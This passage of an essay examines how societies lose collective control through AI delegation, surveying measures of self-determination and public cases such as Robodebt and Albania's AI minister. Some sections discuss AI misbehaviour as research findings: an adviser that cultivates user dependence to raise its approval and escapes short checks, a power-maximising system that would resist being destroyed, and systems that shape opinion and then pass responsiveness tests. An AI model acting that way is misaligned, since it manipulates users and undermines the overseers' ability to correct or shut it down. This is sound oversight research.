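Two years later, governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. They tightened the treaty as evidence and substitutes improved, requiring rich countries to end nearly all production by 1996 and poorer countries by 2010. A shared fund helped poorer countries pay, and limits on trade with outsiders made it costly to stay out. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined. In 2018 scientists noticed that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, the authorities there acted, and emissions fell again. The United Nations' 2022 scientific assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level over most of the world by about 2040, and over the Antarctic by about 2066.

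Ellul's account does not easily explain this case, because CFCs were cheap and worked very well, yet governments gave them up for an end the chemicals had not been designed to serve. Through the treaty, governments also dealt with drift in the way Winner thought difficult, by acting before most of the harm had happened.

A defender of the objection can reply that the ozone problem was unusually easy to solve. A few chemical companies made most of the CFCs, they could profit from selling substitutes, and the danger of skin cancer was simple to explain. Governments signed a climate treaty in 1992, but yearly global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have since risen by more than half. These cases suggest that people can change course deliberately when they can see the harm, have an alternative and can check that everyone complies. Those conditions don't always hold, but the claim that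 nobody has ever controlled anything is false, and losing the ability to meet them would matter. If the same AI systems had monitored the atmosphere, run the factories and reported on compliance, people might have found the rise in emissions much harder to discover.

### How much a little influence is worth

Someone might accept all this and say that people's influence has been so slight that they would hardly miss it. A simple model suggests why that doesn't follow. Suppose that undirected change opens a gap of 10 units every decade between where a society is heading and where its people would want it to head if they thought about it. In the same decade, people close a share *k* of the gap they inherited. Then

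gap next decade = (1 − *k*) × gap this decade + 10.

If *k* is above zero, the gap eventually settles at 10/*k*.

| Share of the gap people close each decade | Where the gap settles |
|---|---|
| 90% | 11 |
| 70% | 14 |
| 20% | 50 |
| 10% | 100 |
| 0% | It grows for ever |

In this model, a people whose influence falls from 90% to 70% would barely notice the difference, but a fall from 20% to zero removes the only thing that kept the gap within limits. People with little influence therefore have more to lose from a further reduction of the same size.

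In the model, undirected change always moves society away from what people want. Hayek would say it often moves society closer, and a benevolent automated government might close the gap without any help. People would then lose their ability to correct society's course but suffer no bad results, and the dispute would again be about whether good results are enough.

### Which humans?

The Swedish example leaves out an awkward fact. In 1955 the country had held an advisory referendum on which side to drive on, and about 83% of voters chose to stay on the left. Parliament later decided otherwise. Swedish traffic was under deliberate human control, but on this question the humans in control were not the majority of voters. (Swedes could still have elected a parliament that reversed the decision.)

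Eagleton makes a harsher version of this point against Runciman, whose subtitle is *How We Gave Control of our Lives to Corporations, States and AIs*. He asks whether "we" includes the millions of Indians who died as a result of British colonialism, the West Africans whom the French state subjugated or the Native Americans whom settlers massacred. He describes the state's history as "Not a handover, but a smash-and-grab" and argues that the state served a particular class.

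The claim that nobody controls the machines can also protect the people who do. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, partly blamed runaway technology for the crimes of the Nazi regime, an excuse that Winner rejects. Marx described the factory as a mechanical monster but insisted that the capitalist who owned it was its master. Ellul and the philosopher Herbert Marcuse thought that the master had become unnecessary. On that view, Winner writes, a ruling class merely has "a comfortable seat for the ride".

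If a few hundred officials or company owners could change the course of a country with an automated government by changing their minds, humans would still control its direction. But the other ten million people would not govern themselves unless those few hundred answered to them. A dictator could also keep "humans in control", so that aim is weaker than collective self-determination.

The argument also changes with the starting point. Suppose that in a neighbouring country of three million people, twelve families own the mines and ports and write the budget. The families then delegate the budget to an automated system.

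| Before | After | What happens to everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Voters can replace the government | Nobody can recall the system | They lose their self-determination |
| Twelve families decide | The families can overrule the system | They still have no say, and the families need them less |
| Twelve families decide | Nobody can recall the system | They have no self-determination to lose, but may lose the chance to win it |
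| Twelve families decide | Ordinary households can overrule the system | They gain a say |

Only the first case fits premise 5 as it stands. A people cannot lose a power it never had, so an opponent of automation in the neighbouring country cannot defend the old budget as self-government. Many people there might reasonably prefer an impartial system to the twelve families.

They could still lose the leverage they would need to win a say later. Britain extended the vote to nearly all adult men and to many women in 1918, after a war in which the state had needed millions of them as soldiers and munitions workers. The electorate grew from about 8 million to about 21 million. Historians disagree about how much the war mattered, since suffrage campaigns had begun decades earlier. Even so, if machines work the mines and guard the ports, the twelve families have less reason to offer anyone a vote,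 which might be partly why they delegate.

The last case in the table has no exact historical equivalent, but machines have given excluded people more influence before. In the 1990s Brazil replaced paper ballots, on which voters had to write a candidate's name or number, with electronic machines that showed the candidate's photograph. The economist Thomas Fujiwara (2015) found that the machines greatly reduced the number of spoiled votes, mainly among less educated people. In effect, they gave the vote to many citizens whose ballots had not counted. States then spent more on health care, and less educated mothers had fewer underweight babies. This is evidence that automation can widen participation, but it does not show that delegating a budget would, because the machines only recorded people's decisions.

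A budget system could do something similar if it asked every household what it needed and explained its choices, and if any 5,000 households could force a binding vote. The former rulers would then have less control over the country, and the country would have more collective self-determination. The twelve families would have to agree to this, and they would be tempted to keep the password. Even if they gave it up, the households might stop reading the budget after twenty good years and lose the ability to replace it. Premises 3 and 4 would then apply to them as to anyone else, but they would have lost a power they had gained through delegation.

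## Tests and measures of whether the direction is still human

People who can force a vote on the public budget but have stopped reading it may find it hard to tell whether they still govern themselves. Even if the budget matches the polls, elections take place on time and nobody complains, they could have lost control years ago. To find out, an assessor has to determine what would happen if people wanted something else. Philosophers have proposed ways of asking that question, and computer scientists have recently tried to quantify the answer, but none of their measures is ready for use on a whole country.

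### The learner and the instructor

The philosopher John Martin Fischer imagines a learner driver in a car with dual controls. She turns right, as she wants to. The instructor is happy with the turn, but if she had tried to go anywhere else, he would have taken over and turned the car right himself. In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), Fischer and Mark Ravizza argue that the learner guides the car, because it turns right as a result of her own reasons and steering, even though she cannot change where it goes. They think guiding it is enough to make her responsible for the turn.

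A driving instructor can change where the car goes, but he isn't guiding it while his hands are in his lap. Like a taxi passenger, he has some claim to have chosen the route only if he is watching the road. A people with a veto over machines' decisions is in the instructor's position. Parliament's right to reject the budget likewise lets it change the outcome, but doesn't make its judgement the reason for the outcome.

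A people could be in the position of a learner driver whose instructor can override the steering. Parliament could write every budget itself, while a system would replace any budget that departed from a fixed plan. If parliament happened to agree with the plan for thirty years, it would guide the country throughout. But the country would have followed the plan whatever parliament thought, so this arrangement fails premise 1, that a people's direction must depend on its own judgement. Fischer and Ravizza were explaining when people deserve blame, and a driver can deserve blame for a turn she couldn't have avoided. Self-government requires a people not only to guide its course but also to be able to change it.

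### Reasons and names

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven adapted the idea of guidance to weapons and driverless cars in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They set two conditions. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances. The tracing condition requires at least one person who designed or operates the system to be in a position to understand what it can do and that others may hold her responsible for its effects.

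Neither condition requires anyone to press a button. A lift, for example, tracks its passengers' reasons well enough without anybody supervising it. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado did press a button, but the best reason not to fire, that the aircraft was friendly, had no effect on what happened.

The imagined country's treasury could fail both the tracking and tracing conditions. Parents have good reasons to keep a village school open, such as sparing their children two hours a day on a bus. If the system can't take those reasons into account, the treasury fails the tracking condition. If the engineers who chose the discount rate have retired and the present officials don't know it exists, the treasury also fails the tracing condition. An assessor can check for this second failure fairly easily by picking a decision and asking who is responsible for it.

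Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's conditions are too weak to establish self-government. They are meant to ensure that some human is responsible for what a machine does, but they don't require that person to answer to anyone else. A country owned by twelve families could meet them with a system that tracked the families' reasons perfectly, as long as each decision could be traced to a well-informed family member.

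### Responsiveness and how to fake it

Responsiveness is the degree to which outcomes would change if people's considered judgements changed. In the simplest case it is a ratio:

*R* = change in the outcome ÷ change in people's considered judgement.

If people come to want 10% more spending on schools and get 10% more, *R* is 1. If they get nothing, it is 0.

Agreement between policy and public opinion is a poor measure of whether the public directs policy. *Testing Theories of American Politics* (Gilens and Page, 2014) compared survey answers about 1,779 proposed policies with what the American government then did. Average citizens often got what they wanted, but their wishes had almost no independent effect once the paper accounted for those of affluent people and interest groups. Critics replied that middle-income and affluent Americans agree on about nine questions in ten, which leaves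 few cases that can show whose wishes count. Both sides can accept that people may get what they want because somebody more powerful wants it too.

Comparing policy with polls misses any influence on opinion before the polls were taken, and AI makes this problem worse. Suppose a winter of cancelled buses convinces people that village schools should get another 10 percentage points of the education budget. They discuss it with their AI assistants and, by the time they are polled, want an increase of only 2 points, which the treasury's system provides. *R* is then 2/2, or 1, a perfect score, when measured against the polls, but 2/10, or 0.2, when measured against what people had concluded from the cancelled buses. A system that shapes opinion and then follows it can therefore pass the test without refusing any request.

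The lower figure isn't automatically the right one. The assistants may have pointed out that a school with nine pupils can't offer chemistry, and people may have been sensible to change their minds. The word "considered" in the definition is meant to allow for this, but someone has to find out what people would think after considering the matter. One way is to pick a few hundred citizens at random and give them several weekends with witnesses and documents that the systems did not select. If they agree with the polls, the polls look more trustworthy. If they want 8 points more for village schools, something has gone wrong with either the panel or the public. Such panels are expensive, their organisers can bias them through the choice of witnesses, and the same assistants have been influencing their members' opinions for years. They are still much better than asking people whether they are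 satisfied.

### Running the system twice

Nobody can rerun history with different voters, but an assessor can run a piece of software again with different inputs. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, build a test of collective control on this fact. They borrow from social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups turn many preferences into one decision. An AI system receives a task *X* and the stated preferences *P* of *n* affected groups, and it produces an outcome *Y*:

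*f*(*X*, *P*₁, …, *P*ₙ) = *Y*.

Social choice theorists judge voting rules by whether they meet certain conditions, and Bachmann and colleagues apply several of these to AI. Participation requires that a group never do worse by stating its preferences than by staying silent. Unanimity requires that the system not choose an outcome if every group prefers another available one. Anonymity requires equal treatment of all groups, but it is nearly worthless by itself because a system that ignores every group also meets it. Since AI systems are complicated and partly random, Bachmann and colleagues suggest counting how often a system breaks each condition rather than demanding perfection.

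They also propose comparing the outcome with the one the system produces without public input. If people prefer the outcome produced without their input, their participation has made things worse. The same comparison can show whether their input matters. Suppose towns send the treasury's system their views on the school budget, and the resulting budget differs noticeably from one drafted without those views in 30% of trials. If two budgets drafted without any views also differ noticeably in 28% of trials, because of randomness in the system, the towns are having almost no effect.

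A group can also lose every decision without any single one looking unfair. Bachmann and colleagues therefore recommend examining long runs of decisions. By one common standard of fairness, a group that makes up a tenth of those affected should be able to determine at least a tenth of the decisions.

This is the most practical of the formal proposals, although Bachmann and colleagues offer it as a framework and report no tests of real systems. Its main weakness is that it takes stated preferences as given, so the treasury would get a perfect score for following the opinions that the assistants had produced. It also leaves the company that controls the system outside the group that states preferences, since the company chooses the function. A system could respond faithfully to public views on every question it received while somebody else chose the questions. Bachmann and colleagues know this,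 and also want people to decide collectively at earlier stages, including whether to build the system and what it should optimise.

They suggest using medians when groups have to agree on a numerical limit, so that extreme proposals carry less weight. If five groups propose maximum error rates of 1%, 2%, 3%, 5% and 40%, the average is 10.2% but the median is 3%.

### Counting bits of influence

A more abstract approach ignores what people want and measures how much difference their actions can make. Alexander Klyubin and colleagues proposed such a measure in 2005 and called it empowerment:

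*E* = max over *p*(*a*) of *I*(*A*; *S*′).

Here *A* is someone's action and *S*′ is the state of the world at some later time. The mutual information between them, *I*(*A*; *S*′), is how much an observer would learn about the later state from knowing the action. It is measured in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. *E* is the highest value of *I*(*A*; *S*′) across all probability distributions *p*(*a*) over the actions.

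If parliament can adopt eight policies and each reliably leads to a different outcome, its empowerment is log₂ 8, or 3 bits, because knowing the policy identifies one outcome out of eight, which would otherwise take three yes-or-no questions. Suppose the treasury's system then adjusts other spending so that each policy leads to one of only two outcomes. Parliament can still debate all eight policies, but its empowerment falls to log₂ 2, or 1 bit. If the system steers every policy to the same outcome, parliament's empowerment is zero. Unreliable execution also reduces empowerment. With two possible outcomes, if parliament gets the wrong one a tenth of the time, its empowerment falls from 1 bit to about 0.53.

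The result in this example depends on when it is measured. Eight budgets might produce eight noticeably different countries next spring but only two after ten years, once the system has corrected each year for what parliament did. An assessor who looked only at next spring would miss parliament's loss of influence.

Empowerment measures how much people's actions can affect what happens later, which a count of parliament's legal powers would not, but it has serious gaps. It treats all differences alike, so a choice between eight postage stamp designs is worth 3 bits, while a choice between war and peace is worth only 1. It also ignores whether people understand what they are doing, so someone with the treasury's password would have enormous empowerment even if they knew nothing about public finance. And calculating it for a country would require knowing where every available policy would lead,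 which politicians have long disagreed about.

### Adding up power across people

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, try to fill some of these gaps. They want AI systems to preserve human power, so they need a way to measure it. They begin with all the goals that a person might have, whether or not she has them now. For each one they take *C*, the probability that she would achieve it if she tried, with a discount for delay. Her individual power is then

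*I* = log₂ Σ *C*²,

where the sum runs over all the possible goals. Someone who can certainly achieve any one of eight goals has 3 bits, as before. Squaring *C* rewards reliability. Four goals that she could each achieve half the time add up to 4 × ¼ = 1, which gives 0 bits, the same as having only one certain outcome.

Unlike empowerment, this measure accounts for human error. A person with thousands of options may choose so badly that she would have more power with fewer.

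Heitzig and Potham then combine the individual figures into one for everybody:

*P* = −log₂ Σ 2^(−*ξI*).

The number *ξ* (xi) sets how strongly inequality lowers the total. With *ξ* at 1, three citizens who have 3 bits each get a total of about 1.4. If one of them has all 9 bits and the other two have none, the total is about −1. The formula gives special protection to a person's last bit of choice. If *k* is at most 2^*ξ* − 1, no gain to *k* other people who have one bit each can make up for taking away one person's only bit. Protecting each citizen of the imagined country in this way against the other 9,999,999 would require a *ξ* of at least 23.3. Heitzig and Potham grant that such strong aversion to inequality may seem extreme, but defend it by appeal to minimal individual rights.

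One advantage of the measure over responsiveness is that it covers every goal people might have, so nobody can raise the score by persuading them to want less. If people give up on a goal because they can't reach it, that goal still counts as out of reach. But if an assistant talks people out of nine goals in ten and leaves all ten within reach, the score doesn't change.

Its main fault as a measure of self-determination is that it adds up individual power. One voter among ten million can do almost nothing about the national budget, so losing the vote would barely lower her score, while having forty schools to choose from would raise it. A well-run colony could therefore score very high. Heitzig and Potham mention in a footnote that one could also calculate the power of groups to achieve shared goals, which the argument about self-determination needs, but they don't develop the idea.

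Heitzig and Potham also work out how an AI system that tried to maximise long-term human power, by their measure, would probably behave. It would sometimes ask people to confirm an order in case it was a mistake. It would usually let people pause it, but would probably stop them from destroying it because they would then lose its help permanently. A society that wanted to keep its power of recall should therefore be wary of giving its systems that aim. These results come from small mathematical models, and Heitzig and Potham call for independent attempts to find faults in the whole approach.

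### Dependence on an adviser

Much of the delegation in the imagined country takes the form of advice, which people are free to ignore. In Oberman (2026), *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, the central quantity is *ε*, the fraction of a person's behaviour that follows an adviser. A driver who asks for directions checks them at first, stops checking because they are usually right, and a year later cannot find the way alone. Her goals haven't changed, but *ε* has grown. In the model, the fraction next time is

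(1 − *δ*)*ε* + *η*(1 − *ε*),

where *η* is how much a message encourages reliance and *δ* is how quickly reliance fades.

Oberman's index of disempowerment compares what a person could have achieved alone at the start with what she can expect now, and it has three parts. For example, a shop owner could earn 100 a year by her own judgement when she first consults an adviser. On its advice she closes the shop, and by her own judgement she could now earn only 80, which adds 20 to the index. She has also come to follow the adviser so closely that, if it gave her the worst possible advice from now on, she could count on only 50, which adds another 30. But the advice is good and she earns 90, so the 40 between 50 and 90 is subtracted. Her disempowerment is 20 + 30 − 40 = 10.

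If the advice were excellent and she earned 110, the index would be −10, which counts as a gain. Anyone who thinks good results make up for dependence will be satisfied with that. Oberman links the worst-case figure of 50 to Pettit's idea of non-domination, because that figure depends on what the adviser could do, not on what it does. A follower of Pettit would therefore consider the loss of 30 separately, because it stays the same however kind the adviser is.

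The model is also relevant to safety checks. Oberman considers an adviser whose reward is the user's approval, and assumes that users who rely on it more also approve of it more. Encouraging reliance lowers approval slightly at first and raises it later, so it increases the adviser's total reward only if the relationship lasts. With the numbers in his example, an adviser whose memory of the user is wiped after 15 exchanges does best by simply answering. If the wipe comes after 16 exchanges, it does better by cultivating reliance. With no wipe, the best strategy is to cultivate reliance for 64 exchanges, until the user follows the advice about 47% of the time.

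A regulator who tested the adviser in one short session would therefore find nothing wrong. Oberman shows that a single check at launch cannot limit the eventual loss, because the conversation changes the quantity being checked. A firm cap on *ε* would limit how much more control the person could lose, and frequent memory wipes would remove the reason to cultivate reliance. Neither measure would reopen the shop, and both would make a good adviser less useful.

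The index covers one person and one adviser, and it omits two important kinds of change. One is change in what the person wants, which Oberman leaves to future work, so the index misses the parents who learned to prefer large schools. The other is the decline of skills through disuse. The work is entirely mathematical, and nobody has yet measured *ε* in this way for real users. Researchers could probably do so by occasionally giving people bad advice in a harmless setting and recording how often they followed it, as Shaw and Nave did with their puzzles.

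### How assistants treat their users

Another option is to test the machines. In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tested 25 language models for six kinds of behaviour that the researchers believe support human agency. They define agency as a person's capacity to shape her future deliberately through her own actions. An AI model wrote imaginary user messages, and the researchers kept 500 for each behaviour. A second model then scored the replies, deducting points for particular faults.

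| Behaviour | What the imaginary user does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Asking clarifying questions | Leaves out crucial information | 24.2% |
| Avoiding value manipulation | Puts an odd value, such as a love of palindromes, before money or other benefits | 42.1% |
| Correcting misinformation | Includes one false claim in a dense paragraph | 39.6% |
| Deferring important decisions | Asks the model to make a major life decision and promises to act on it | 39.2% |
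| Encouraging learning | Asks for help in finding an answer without being told it | 33.5% |
| Maintaining social boundaries | Invites the model to be a partner or personal adviser | 33.0% |

Anthropic's models averaged 59.5% on leaving important decisions to the user, compared with 42.5% for Google's, 30.3% for Meta's, 26.1% for OpenAI's and 17.8% for xAI's. Anthropic's models had the best overall results but were the worst at avoiding value manipulation, scoring 25.1%, because they tended to steer users back towards the money.

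Newer models did not always do better. Several recent ones asked far more clarifying questions than their predecessors, but the scores of Anthropic's models on social boundaries fell from around 90% for the Claude 3.5 generation to between 12% and 24% for Claude 4. Sturgeon and colleagues conclude that we can't rely on general progress in AI to bring more support for agency. That seems fair, and the fall also shows that companies can change this behaviour considerably, whether or not they mean to.

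It is less clear how much the scores can be trusted. Sturgeon and colleagues had 468 people rate 900 of the replies. The scoring model's scores agreed moderately with the average human rating (0.58 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), while individual people's ratings agreed less with the average of the others (0.32). This suggests that the model is a reasonable stand-in for a group of people who don't agree much about what supports agency. Some of the criteria are debatable. An experienced user may prefer a sensible guess to a clarifying question, and a lonely user may be well aware that she is talking to a machine.

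Every test also consists of a single message and a single reply, so the benchmark can't detect the slow growth of reliance in Oberman's model. The newest models in the published results, GPT-5, Grok-4 and Claude 4.1 Opus, date from the summer of 2025, and their makers have since replaced them. Sturgeon and colleagues themselves warn against using the scores as a league table or a target. A high score would mean that a model behaved well towards imaginary users. It would not show what happened to real ones, for which one needs studies of actual conversations such as *Who's in Charge?*

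### Low influence and lost influence

None of these measures distinguishes having little influence now from losing it permanently. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) uses a separate quantity for each: the level of effective human agency at a given time, from 0 to 1, and the probability that people will avoid permanently losing that agency, given that a hazardous process is under way.

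The level of present influence and the chance of avoiding permanent loss can rank countries in opposite orders. A country that has suspended its elections during a war might have a level of 0.2 but a 95% chance of avoiding permanent loss, because everyone expects the elections to return and the parties are still organised. The imagined country might have a level of 0.6, since people still vote and sometimes save a ferry, but only a 50% chance, because fewer people each year are able to run the treasury. A survey of present influence would show the country at war as the greater concern, even though the imagined country is more likely to suffer permanent loss.

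Those numbers are invented, and Sienicki and Sienicki offer no calibrated scale to replace them. They also leave open how to count influence that is unevenly spread. But they do say that a claim of permanent loss requires showing that people no longer have any realistic means of restoring their influence. A low level of influence, or a low estimated chance of keeping it, is not enough. This requirement makes premise 4 easier to investigate, because an assessor can look for such means one at a time. Hobbes's fixed day for the people to meet was one example.

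### The index that does not exist yet

It would be convenient to have a figure for lost human influence, like the inflation rate for prices. The published summary of Rob Wiblin's August 2025 interview with David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, lists a "Gradual Disempowerment Index" among several emerging projects. It describes the index as an attempt to track how much agency people are losing over time, but gives no results or method. A website called *Tracking AI Influence* already gathers indicators of AI's growing role in the economy, culture and social life, but these don't directly measure loss of human control.

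The essay *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* objects that many existing proposals can't distinguish loss of control from higher productivity. If programmers use AI to write all their code, the adoption figure is the same whether they have lost control of their work or are simply getting more of it done. The essay suggests adding other evidence, such as interviews with the people concerned. This would help, although people who feel more in control are sometimes wrong.

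Better data would help more, but hardly anyone collects it. In *The Agentic Economy*, Gondauri and Batiashvili (2026) had to rely on figures for AI investment, adoption, industrial robots, electricity and jobs, which they concede do not directly measure how much firms have delegated. They write that comparable data on delegated tasks and on how often people override the machines "are not yet available globally". Companies that sell AI agents hold some of this information, as Anthropic's counts of interruptions and approvals show, but governments don't require them to publish it.

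An index would also have to cover both explicit control and implicit alignment, the two influences that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Votes and purchases are fairly easy to count. Measuring implicit alignment would require figures such as the share of public revenue that comes from wages. In the imagined country, an index based only on elections would not have shown the fall in that share.

The rating should be the lowest of the parts' scores, which is more informative than their average. If people score 10 out of 10 for assembling, informing themselves and agreeing on an alternative, but 0 for enforcing it, their average is 7.5 even though they cannot take back the treasury. Using the lowest score would also make it harder for a government to improve its rating by holding more public meetings.

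### What each test can and cannot detect

| Test or measure | What it measures | What it needs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance and ability to change course | Whether people's own judgement produces the outcome, and whether they could produce another | Records of who decided and why, and trials of the power to overrule | Judgement that the system has shaped |
| Tracking and tracing | Whether the system responds to human reasons, and whether a person answers for it | Design records, interviews and test cases | Control by a few people who answer to nobody |
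| Responsiveness | How far outcomes follow changes in considered judgement | Years of data on opinion and policy, and independent panels | Shaped opinion, if it relies on polls alone |
| Social-choice conditions | How often a system ignores or harms those who give it their views | Access to the system and repeated runs | Who chooses the questions, and where the views came from |
| Empowerment | How many different outcomes people's actions can bring about | A model of where each action leads | Whether the differences matter or people understand them |
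| Aggregate human power | How many goals people could achieve, with extra weight for the weakest | A model of society and of human error | Collective power, and changes in what people want |
| Dependence on an adviser | What a person has lost by relying on advice, less what she has gained | Trials of how often people follow bad advice, and of what they can do alone | Changed wants, declining skills and whole institutions |
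| Benchmark of assistants | How models treat imaginary users | Access to the models | Long relationships and effects on real people |
| Level of agency and chance of permanent loss | Present influence, and the prospect of keeping or regaining it | Evidence about the means of restoration | How influence is shared, and anything that depends on an agreed scale |
| Figures for AI adoption | How much people use AI | Surveys and company data | Whether people have gained or lost control |

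The most common gap in these tests and measures is that they don't account for how people's wants may have been shaped. Empowerment and aggregate human power are hard to manipulate by changing people's wants because they ignore those wants, but this also means they can't detect the change. Of the remedies here, only an independent panel addresses the problem directly, and it is an organisational remedy rather than a mathematical one.

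The measures in the table that come closest to measuring collective self-determination require either long historical records or a model of an entire society, whereas those researchers can already calculate describe single users and single machines. It therefore makes sense to start with an institution between these scales, such as a ministry or a research council.

### A checklist for one institution

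An assessor with a few months and full access could apply the following checks to the imagined country's treasury. The weakest result should count for more than the average.

1. Find the hidden choices of ends. List the goals, measures and rates that the system works to, and find out who last changed each of them and when.
2. Find out what happens when nobody acts. For the last hundred important decisions, record whether someone had to say yes or merely failed to say no, and how long they had.
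3. Plant some bad proposals. Insert proposals that people would clearly reject into the normal flow, with a safeguard to prevent them from taking effect, and count how many the staff catch.
4. Change the public's views. Run the system with and without them, and compare the difference with the variation between two identical runs.
5. Convene an independent panel. Give randomly chosen citizens time and sources that the system did not select, then compare their conclusions with the polls and with the budget.
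6. Ask for names. Pick ten decisions at random and find a person who can explain each one, who could have changed it and who would have to answer for it. Then find out to whom.
7. Hold a drill. Have the staff produce and pay out a small part of the budget without the system, measure how long they take, and compare that with how long the country could wait. Repeat the drill every year, since the trend matters more than a single result.
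8. Find out who could obstruct a takeover. List everyone whose help or permission it would require, including the supplier, and write down what each would lose.

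## Who decides now in governments and AI laboratories

People without an assessor's access can still ask four questions about a real delegation: who sets the goals, what happens if nobody acts, who can overrule the system, and whether people could do without it. Public records now answer most of these questions for a few systems in governments and AI companies. The answers need some care because governments have announced systems they had not yet built, and AI companies keep much of what they know private.

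### Australia's automated debts

In 2015 the Australian government began an automated search for welfare recipients it had supposedly overpaid, going back to payments from 2010–11. According to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the Department of Human Services developed the proposal and the Minister for Social Services put it forward as a budget measure.

A computer compared the earnings people had reported to the welfare agency with those their employers had reported to the tax office. The tax figures covered a whole year, but benefits depended on earnings in each fortnight, so the computer spread the year's earnings evenly. Suppose a student earns A$26,000 working from July to December, then lives on a benefit from January to June and truthfully reports no earnings. Averaged over the year's 26 fortnights, her earnings are A$1,000 a fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents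 for every dollar earned above A$400 a fortnight, the computer calculates an overpayment of A$300 for each of the 13 fortnights she received it, and she gets a bill for A$3,900 that she doesn't owe.

The bill stood unless she disproved it, which might require payslips from several years earlier. Peter Whiteford, a professor who analysed the scheme for the royal commission, wrote in The Conversation that averaging was especially unsuitable for students because Australia's tax year and academic year don't coincide. He had warned about the mistake in 2017, and told the ANU Reporter that he thought at the time "they can't possibly have done that".

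Australia's Robodebt scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people between July 2015 and November 2019, or roughly A$4,000 each, according to Mortgage Business. In *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese quoted the commission's finding that the scheme was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The commission heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

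A recipient could get the computer's calculation of her own debt overturned, but she could not stop the scheme. Tribunal members repeatedly rejected income averaging. The department did not appeal, and the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so each ruling helped one person and the department kept sending letters. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that the scheme outlasted several inquiries by oversight agencies. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary of the commission's report, dates heavy public criticism to the end of 2016. The government did not announce until November 2019 that it would stop raising debts solely from averaged income. That month it also conceded in the Federal Court that a debt it had claimed from Deanna Amato, a Melbourne woman, was unlawful.

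Ministers could have ended Robodebt years earlier, and no technical obstacle prevented them. Staff had checked such cases by hand before 2015, and benefits were still paid on time after the averaging stopped. The scheme therefore does not support premise 4, that people eventually can't take the power back. It does show that the power to withdraw a system does little to help the people affected when somebody else holds that power. The government expected the scheme to save money, and the people harmed by its errors were among the poorest in the country.

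The case supports premise 2 only in part. Hundreds of thousands of debts depended on a calculation that nobody had checked for the person concerned. But humans had chosen the calculation and the goal behind it, so the government still set the direction of welfare policy. Pettit would probably say that officials dominated the recipients and the computer made it easy to do so.

One of the commission's 57 recommendations, The Standard reported, was for a body with the power to monitor automated decision-making. Such a body could notice a pattern across thousands of cases that a tribunal hearing one appeal at a time will usually miss.

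### Albania's virtual minister

Robodebt was more powerful in practice than its builders admitted. Albania's AI minister seems to have been less powerful than its builders claimed.

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as his minister for public procurement. Diella had begun that year as a virtual assistant on the government's online services platform. According to Reporter.gr's *Ράμα*, Rama said it would manage and award all public tenders and make them completely free of corruption, but the government gave no details of how humans would oversee it. If he had carried this out, a machine would have chosen who built Albania's roads. It would also have had to weigh price against quality, which in practice means deciding some of the goals of procurement.

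Diella's role has been more modest in practice. McGill International Review's *Transparent, Incorruptible—and Unaccountable?* noted that the government would not leave procurement to Diella alone. After the appointment, the economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, still described the use of AI in procurement as a goal for the autumn of the following year, according to a government notice, the Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*. In November 2026 Diella acted as a spokesman, presenting a new model of centralised procurement in a video (24 Orë, *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*, 2026).

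At the presentation of the new model, Rama announced that a second system, Gjoni, would "soon appear" and handle a range of procurement processes. Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created* quotes him as saying that the two systems together will have much greater control. He also promised that losing bidders could check every page by hand, and that the process would not be "closed off on Diella's screen". It is good news for anyone worried about premise 4 that, more than a year after the appointment, he was still speaking of the machines' control in the future tense and had added a human check that his first announcement lacked.

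The case is more troubling for accountability. Rama had said that Diella had no personal interests, but the people who build and maintain such a system do. ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) reports that by the first anniversary of the appointment, investigators were looking into an alleged bid-rigging scheme at the agency that had developed Diella. Even if the allegations are false, whoever can change the scoring of bids can favour a friend without bribing anyone, although the software itself has no personal interests. A human minister who awarded bad contracts could also lose her job, but dismissing an avatar would achieve nothing.

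### Lawmaking in the United Arab Emirates

The imagined country's justice ministry had a system that looked for contradictions in the law and wrote amending statutes. The United Arab Emirates plans something close to this. In January 2026 its government published a white paper on "regulatory intelligence", prepared with the technology company Presight and the consultancy PwC. The plan includes a live digital model of the country's laws that would monitor changes, simulate their effects on the economy and society, and propose amendments. The state news agency, WAM, reports that the government also wants to link the model to the enforcement of laws and their application in court (*UAE Government launches at World Economic Forum in Davos its 1st Whitepaper*, 2026).

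The UAE's plan still requires human approval to change the law, so the law stays as it is if nobody acts. Nandkeolyar reports in *UAE introduces inaugural whitepaper on regulatory intelligence at Davos* that AI would be an assistant and human judgement the final authority.

This protection depends on how many amendments arrive. If 20 government lawyers each need a week to examine an amendment properly and work 45 weeks a year, they can examine 900 a year. If a system that monitors the economy in real time proposes 9,000, each amendment gets half a day of one lawyer's time. The lawyers would still sign every amendment and have the final authority, as the Patriot crew in Iraq did, but the public could learn much less from their signatures.

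The government's wider ambitions make this a fair worry. In April 2026 the cabinet announced that it wanted, within two years, to move half of federal government sectors, services and operations to agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks by themselves). Mondaq's *The UAE Artificial Intelligence And Data Authority* describes the body the country set up in June to coordinate this work. The lawmaking system seems to be at an earlier stage. On 20 November 2026, Al Bayan's *مريم الحمادي* reported a minister, Maryam Al Hammadi, as saying that the government was developing it.

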